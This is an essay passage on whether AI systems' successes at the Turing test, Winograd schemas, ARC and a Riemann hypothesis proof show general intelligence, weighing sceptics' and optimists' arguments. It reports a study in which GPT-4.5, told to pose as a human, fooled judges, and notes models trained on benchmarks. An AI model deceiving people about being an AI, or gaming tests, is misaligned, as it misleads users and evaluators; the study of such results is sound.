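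Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a model without any would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model so that it needs no persona prompt. These replies are reasonable, but the basic prompt had already told the models to pass as human. As Jones and Bergen acknowledge, the failures with that prompt suggest that even very capable models could not easily work out how to do so.

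Jones and Bergen also argue that superficial tricks cannot explain the wins, because in each game the machine had to seem more human than a real person. This argument is less convincing, because a machine can win through style alone if that is what the judge goes by. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the human witnesses might have done equally well if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

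### What the judges looked for

Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about matters such as opinions, emotions and humour in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). A critic can therefore object that most games did not test the abilities Turing had in mind when he wrote about sonnets and chess. This objection relies on data from the experiments, so no one could have made it beforehand.

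The judges had some reason to avoid such questions, however, since computers now excel at logic and arithmetic. They reached some of their most accurate verdicts by taking a witness's ignorance, rather than intelligence, as a sign of being human. Hayes and Ford had reported a similar case from the Loebner competition, where some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs.

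If ignorance can help a witness to pass, the test cannot be a simple measure of intelligence. Jones and Bergen concluded that it measures humanlikeness, a claim they stated firmly in the preprint but presented in *PNAS* as one interpretation. They suggested that in 1950 a lack of intelligence may have seemed the main thing that would give a machine away, but machines have since improved and other differences now stand out.

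They think the test measures how well a witness matches the judge's idea of a human, or fails to match the judge's idea of an AI. This would explain how GPT-4.5 could beat real people at seeming human. It also fits some verdicts on ELIZA, which a few judges took for the human because they did not expect an AI to be sarcastic or rude.

Jones and Bergen published this interpretation along with the passing result, but the idea was much older. *Turing Test: 50 Years Later* (Saygin, Cicekli and Akman, 2000) traces a version of it to P. H. Millar, who argued in 1973 that the game tests whether machines have specifically human intelligence. In 1995 Hayes and Ford wrote that the game inevitably becomes a test of how well people can tell humans from machines imitating them.

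### Could a machine pass without thinking?

Some objections would apply even to a long test with expert judges. They matter because people have used the 2025 result to argue that general intelligence has arrived.

In 1964 the philosopher Keith Gunderson imagined a game in which a judge puts a foot through a hole in a wall and has to tell whether a man or a woman is stepping on it. A box that drops a rock on the foot might fool the judge as often as a person does, but that would not show that rocks can imitate people. Gunderson's point was that how something is done matters as well as the result. He also compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" but can only show that it picks up dust. As Saygin and colleagues recount, John Stevenson replied in 1976 that a machine would need many abilities to do well in Turing's game. That reply works better for the wide-ranging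 questions Turing imagined than for games that are mostly small talk.

Block's 1981 paper contains the best-known argument of this kind, based on an idea that McCarthy had mentioned in passing in 1956. The number of conversations that someone could type in an hour is enormous but finite, because a person can type only so many sentences in that time. In Block's thought experiment, programmers pick out all the conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would, and record them on tape.

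When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, chooses one and prints its fourth. It repeats this until the hour is up.

The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types, but it only looks up answers. Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He concluded that sensible behaviour is not enough for intelligence, because how a system produces that behaviour also matters.

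One objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block took an estimate of 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and supposed that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That gives 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was disputing a claim about what intelligence is. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later critique, disputes his conclusion because the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

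The philosopher James Moor had already argued in 1976 that passing the test is evidence of thinking rather than a definition of it, and that later discoveries about how the machine works could show that conclusion to be wrong. Block's example is no objection to this reading, because anyone who found that the machine used a look-up table would no longer take its pass as evidence of thinking.

GPT-4.5 is not a look-up table of this kind, since no computer could store that many conversations. Block also accepted that a machine equipped to learn and solve problems could be intelligent. His argument shows that passing the test does not prove intelligence, but it does not show that GPT-4.5 lacks it. Another of his suggestions is closer to the 2025 experiments. He pointed out that people get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine with a modest store of replies and some tricks might do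 as well as most of them.

By July 2024, the common objections to Turing's test included the prediction that generative AI would soon pass it without thinking, according to Proudfoot's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Proudfoot considered all claims that a system had already passed premature. Jones and Bergen posted their results eight months later.

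## When is it fair to discount a passed test?

People who discount AI's success at chess, the Winograd schemas and the Turing test cite the same results as those who accuse them of moving the goalposts. Both arguments are easier to assess one step at a time.

### Two arguments about the same record

The case for discounting a pass runs as follows:

1. A test result is good evidence of intelligence only if the test is valid for the kind of system that took it.
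2. Chess, Winograd schemas and the Turing test were not valid for machines, because a machine could pass them without general intelligence.
3. So the passes prove little, and researchers need better tests.

Validity comes in degrees, so a flawed test can still provide some evidence. Critics who claim that a machine could pass a test without general intelligence also need evidence besides the pass itself. For Deep Blue, they had it, because the machine could only play chess. GPT-4.5 can do much more than chat, and a critic who says it must have passed without intelligence because it is only a language model has assumed the conclusion. The search for better tests will never end if critics discount each new test as soon as a machine passes it.

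That last worry leads to the case against the sceptics:

1. Sceptics said that certain tasks required intelligence.
2. When machines did those tasks, sceptics said that the tasks had never required it, and named harder ones.
3. They will do the same after any future success, so their doubt is unfalsifiable.

But different sceptics have held different views. Polanyi dismissed chess long before Deep Blue, and several researchers doubted the Winograd challenge years before a machine passed it. An accuser needs to find someone who endorsed a test before the pass and dropped it afterwards. Hofstadter did this with chess, and Davis and Morgenstern did it with the schemas, but they had learned that one of their beliefs was false. A few past retreats don't show that sceptics will retreat after every future success, and the experiments on the AI effect give little support for such a habit. Even a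 doubt that really is unfalsifiable counts only against the doubter and is no evidence that the machine is intelligent.

### How much a pass should change an estimate

Some invented numbers show where the two camps part. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI systems are intelligent, and that 90 of those 100 would pass a certain test. If 5% of the 900 unintelligent systems also pass, they add 45 false passes. Then 90 of the 135 passes come from intelligent systems, so a pass raises the estimate that a system is intelligent from 10% to 67%. If 60% of the unintelligent systems pass, they add 540 false passes, and the estimate rises only to 14%. Bayes' theorem gives the general rule, where *f* is the false-pass rate:

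P(intelligent, given a pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × *f*)

Two people can therefore agree about everything except *f* and draw nearly opposite conclusions from the same result. Much of the dispute about goalposts is over who may revise *f* after a pass, and why. Someone who learns that a model still beats chance on Winograd schemas with both nouns deleted has a reason to raise it. It is not a good reason to argue that the machine passed, that it is not intelligent, and that unintelligent machines must therefore pass easily.

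Sceptics who confidently predicted failure were relying on a false-pass rate of something like 5%, at which only 13.5% of the 1,000 systems would pass. At a rate of 60%, 63% would pass. Sceptics can adopt the higher rate after a system passes, but they must also revise the theory that produced their prediction, as Hofstadter did in public.

The same applies to optimists, because changing a forecast's date without saying what was wrong with the earlier reasoning is no better than changing the test. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* rates that forecast as mostly false. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, points out that Musk now expects AI to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

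### The exchange in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego accuse critics of a double standard. They argue that current language models already have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Their co-author Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the three-party Turing tests.

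Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in a report for their university. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. They judge that the leading models meet the lower two tiers and that hardly any person meets the third.

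Chen and colleagues argue that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, often on weaker evidence than language models now provide. We do not "peer inside their heads to verify understanding", they write in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* They answer the objection that models invent facts by pointing out that people have false memories, and the objection that models have no bodies by pointing out that nobody thought less of Stephen Hawking's intelligence because he worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

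Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their response in *Nature*, that high scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) are weak evidence of general intelligence. Developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks or on closely similar material. The paper cites a study of medical models that stayed accurate when key inputs were missing but became unstable after minor changes to the problems. In another study, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but gave confident verdicts where people withheld judgment for lack of evidence.

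These findings are the strongest part of the reply because they concern what models do outside the disputed tests. The reply's use of Eugene Goostman is weaker because GPT-4.5 has since done far better than that program.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse the optimists of moving the goalposts the other way, by redefining AGI as strong performance on benchmarks. They say the term originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and they cite a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter: an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. The charge is only partly fair to Chen and colleagues, who use test results as evidence of AGI and do not define it by them. But Chen and colleagues do hold that intelligence requires no autonomy, while Legg and Hutter's definition is about agents pursuing goals. The definition is also awkward for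 Quattrociocchi and colleagues, because it concerns only what an agent achieves, and they complain elsewhere that behaviour reveals too little about the processes behind it.

A year before the exchange, Marcus (2025) forecast in *Review of past predictions* that people would "play games to weaken the definition" of AGI, or define it in financial terms. There is some evidence that the definition has also become more demanding. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president who argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. *Turing cycles*, a blog reply to Chen and colleagues, objects to the question itself, arguing that human-level intelligence consists of intertwined abilities and that a machine may have only some of them.

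### Is it biased to ask how a system was made?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the charge of a double standard. In a comment on Daily Nous, he argues that how a system came about is evidence like any other. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but a glance is no longer enough if the shopper learns that many people have been working hard to make things that only look like fruit. Similarly, we may infer intelligence from a person's answers because we know that a human brain produced them without help from a phone. The same answers from a machine that engineers built are weaker evidence of intelligence.

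In terms of the invented example, Maudlin is saying that the false-pass rate depends on who takes the test. This is a good reason to treat people and machines differently when the test measures resemblance to humans, since developers train language models on human writing and GPT-4.5 had instructions to pass as human. It is a weaker reason when an answer must be right and not just look right, as when the task is to find a new proof.

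Maudlin also uses Block's look-up table to show that good output can never establish intelligence by itself. He says intelligence depends on whether a system does something appropriately similar to what we do. But he concedes that we do not understand how we do it, which makes it hard to tell whether a machine meets his standard.

### Four questions about an objection

The invented example and Maudlin's argument suggest four questions to put to anyone who discounts a pass:

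- Did someone make the objection in advance?
- Does it rest on evidence other than the pass?
- Would the critic apply it to people in the same position?
- Does the critic say what would count as success?

An objection made before a machine passes a test deserves extra weight because nobody can have invented it to explain the pass away. Later objections can still be sound. For example, nobody could have known that most judges in the 2025 experiments would make small talk until those experiments were run. It also matters whether the critic would have counted any success as evidence. If passing a test could not raise their estimate of a machine's intelligence, failing it cannot lower that estimate either, so a critic who dismisses all successes in advance cannot fairly cite the failures.

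The complaint about training for the test meets most of these criteria. Critics of the Winograd challenge made it years before the pass, and there is separate evidence that benchmarks can mislead. Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports a review that found invalid questions in widely used benchmarks, from 2% of one mathematics test to 42% of another. The same complaint would apply to people, because a student who has already seen the exam paper shows little by passing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are less clear about what would count as success, because they name properties such as reliability in new situations and autonomous pursuit of goals but don't specify a test or a score.

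Maudlin's objection is old and rests on facts about how engineers build models. He would also apply it to a person with a hidden phone. When another reader asked whether any performance could persuade him, he said that output alone could not. That leaves evidence about a machine's inner workings, though he does not say what to look for.

We should ask similar questions about claims that a machine has succeeded. Chen and colleagues require no more of machines than they do of people, and their three tiers make their claim specific. But they published the tiers after models had already met two of them, so the tiers don't count as a commitment made in advance. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a vaguer claim when the company released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, and no test result could refute it. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, notes that Brockman welcomed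 listeners to "the AGI era" without saying that anyone had measured AGI and found that Astra had it.

### Replacing a passed test

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, gave a general reason for distrusting tests like chess. He argued that skill at a task is not intelligence, because designers can produce skill by building in knowledge of the task or by giving the system unlimited practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets.

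Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) applies this idea. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so practice on old puzzles shouldn't help much.

A reason like this makes renewal, the replacement of a passed test with a better one, different from moving the goalposts. Chollet stated it before any machine had passed his test, and it applies to people as well. A pupil who solves an unfamiliar problem shows more than a pupil who has memorised the answer. But Chen and colleagues reject the emphasis on efficiency. A reader on Daily Nous quotes them as saying that someone who takes ten years to master chess is just as good a player as someone who takes one year. That is true of skill at chess, but they and Chollet disagree about whether the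 faster learner is more intelligent.

AI systems' scores on the ARC tests have risen quickly. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the competition on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and puts the test-taker into small interactive worlds without explaining the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

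Astra scored 99.9% with software suited to OpenAI's models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the difference to the software, because Astra still scored 96.7% with it when its reasoning effort was set to none. Before Astra's release, Bigio and Sanders had made the opposite case for OpenAI, blaming some of its models' low scores on a generic setup that discarded their reasoning between steps.

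Here the developer is discounting a failure, and the four questions work just as well. Bigio and Sanders had independent evidence, because changing two settings tripled the scores. Their objection also holds for people, who would struggle with an unfamiliar game if they forgot their reasoning after every move. But 99.9% is then a score for the model and its software together, so comparing it with another model's score under the standard setup would be misleading.

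Replacing passed tests with new ones also has a weakness. Designers have little use for a new test that machines already pass, so they tend to choose tasks that current systems do poorly on. Failing such a task shows that machines lack some ability, but it does not show that this ability is what separates intelligence from skill.

### A critic's advance commitment

Marcus has also said in advance what would impress him. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. According to *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the loser will give money to charity, $2,000 if it is Marcus and $20,000 if it is Brundage. A panel of judges will decide who wins.

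Ordinary adults can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. Others are for experts, such as writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Four are hard even for the most capable people: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

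The bet counts against the claim that sceptics' doubt is unfalsifiable. Marcus has also kept his targets fairly steady. Fortune (2022) published five tests of his, and four reappear in the bet almost unchanged. He and Brundage dropped the fifth, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they did not want the outcome to depend on robotics. They later made the mathematical task easier after a mathematician questioned how it was set up.

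To do eight of the ten, however, a system must do at least two of the four hardest, which almost nobody could do. Passing would therefore be strong evidence of general intelligence, but most people would fail too, so failing would be weak evidence against it.

The bet is still open. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote on 3 September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Marcus is a party to the bet, and he wrote this before the mathematical results of that autumn.

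### After the Riemann hypothesis

Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted AI's first solutions to open problems, which included some from a list the mathematician Paul Erdős left. They said these proofs mainly showed an ability to search and recombine existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure. They added that models depended on people to set the task, check the work and correct it.

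On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude and Alpöge also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community verified it. The hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics, so the result can't be discounted on the grounds that the problem was obscure.

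In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) mocks a label that critics have used for language models since 2021. As Johnson describes their criticism, models only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. The proof refutes that prediction. Critics can still call the work recombination, but they must then accept that recombination can solve new problems.

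The objection about human help has held up better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a letter in which Alpöge says he guided the work towards a combination of two ideas before Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" two days after the announcement, but stressed this guidance and wrote that if AGI had arrived, the process would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. It is fair to give Alpöge much of the credit, but a test of general intelligence that requires proving the Riemann hypothesis without help sets a standard that no person had met in 167 years.

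Marcus also compared the proof to Deep Blue's win, as a special-purpose use of brute force that did not generalise. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Claude, unlike Deep Blue, is a general system. His better argument is that Lean and its huge library of checked mathematics let Claude confirm each step, and that fields like medicine and business have no equivalent. This objection is also fair in its timing, because Marcus had already written in his September post on Astra that he expected the best performance in "verifiable domains".

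Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, drew a more alarming conclusion from the same feature. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he said that people had long named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and that a week earlier forecasters still didn't expect one until 2035. He thinks the methods should make AI very good at anything that can definitely be tested, including the work of improving AI. He and Marcus agree that checkable answers were crucial, but disagree about how much important work has them.
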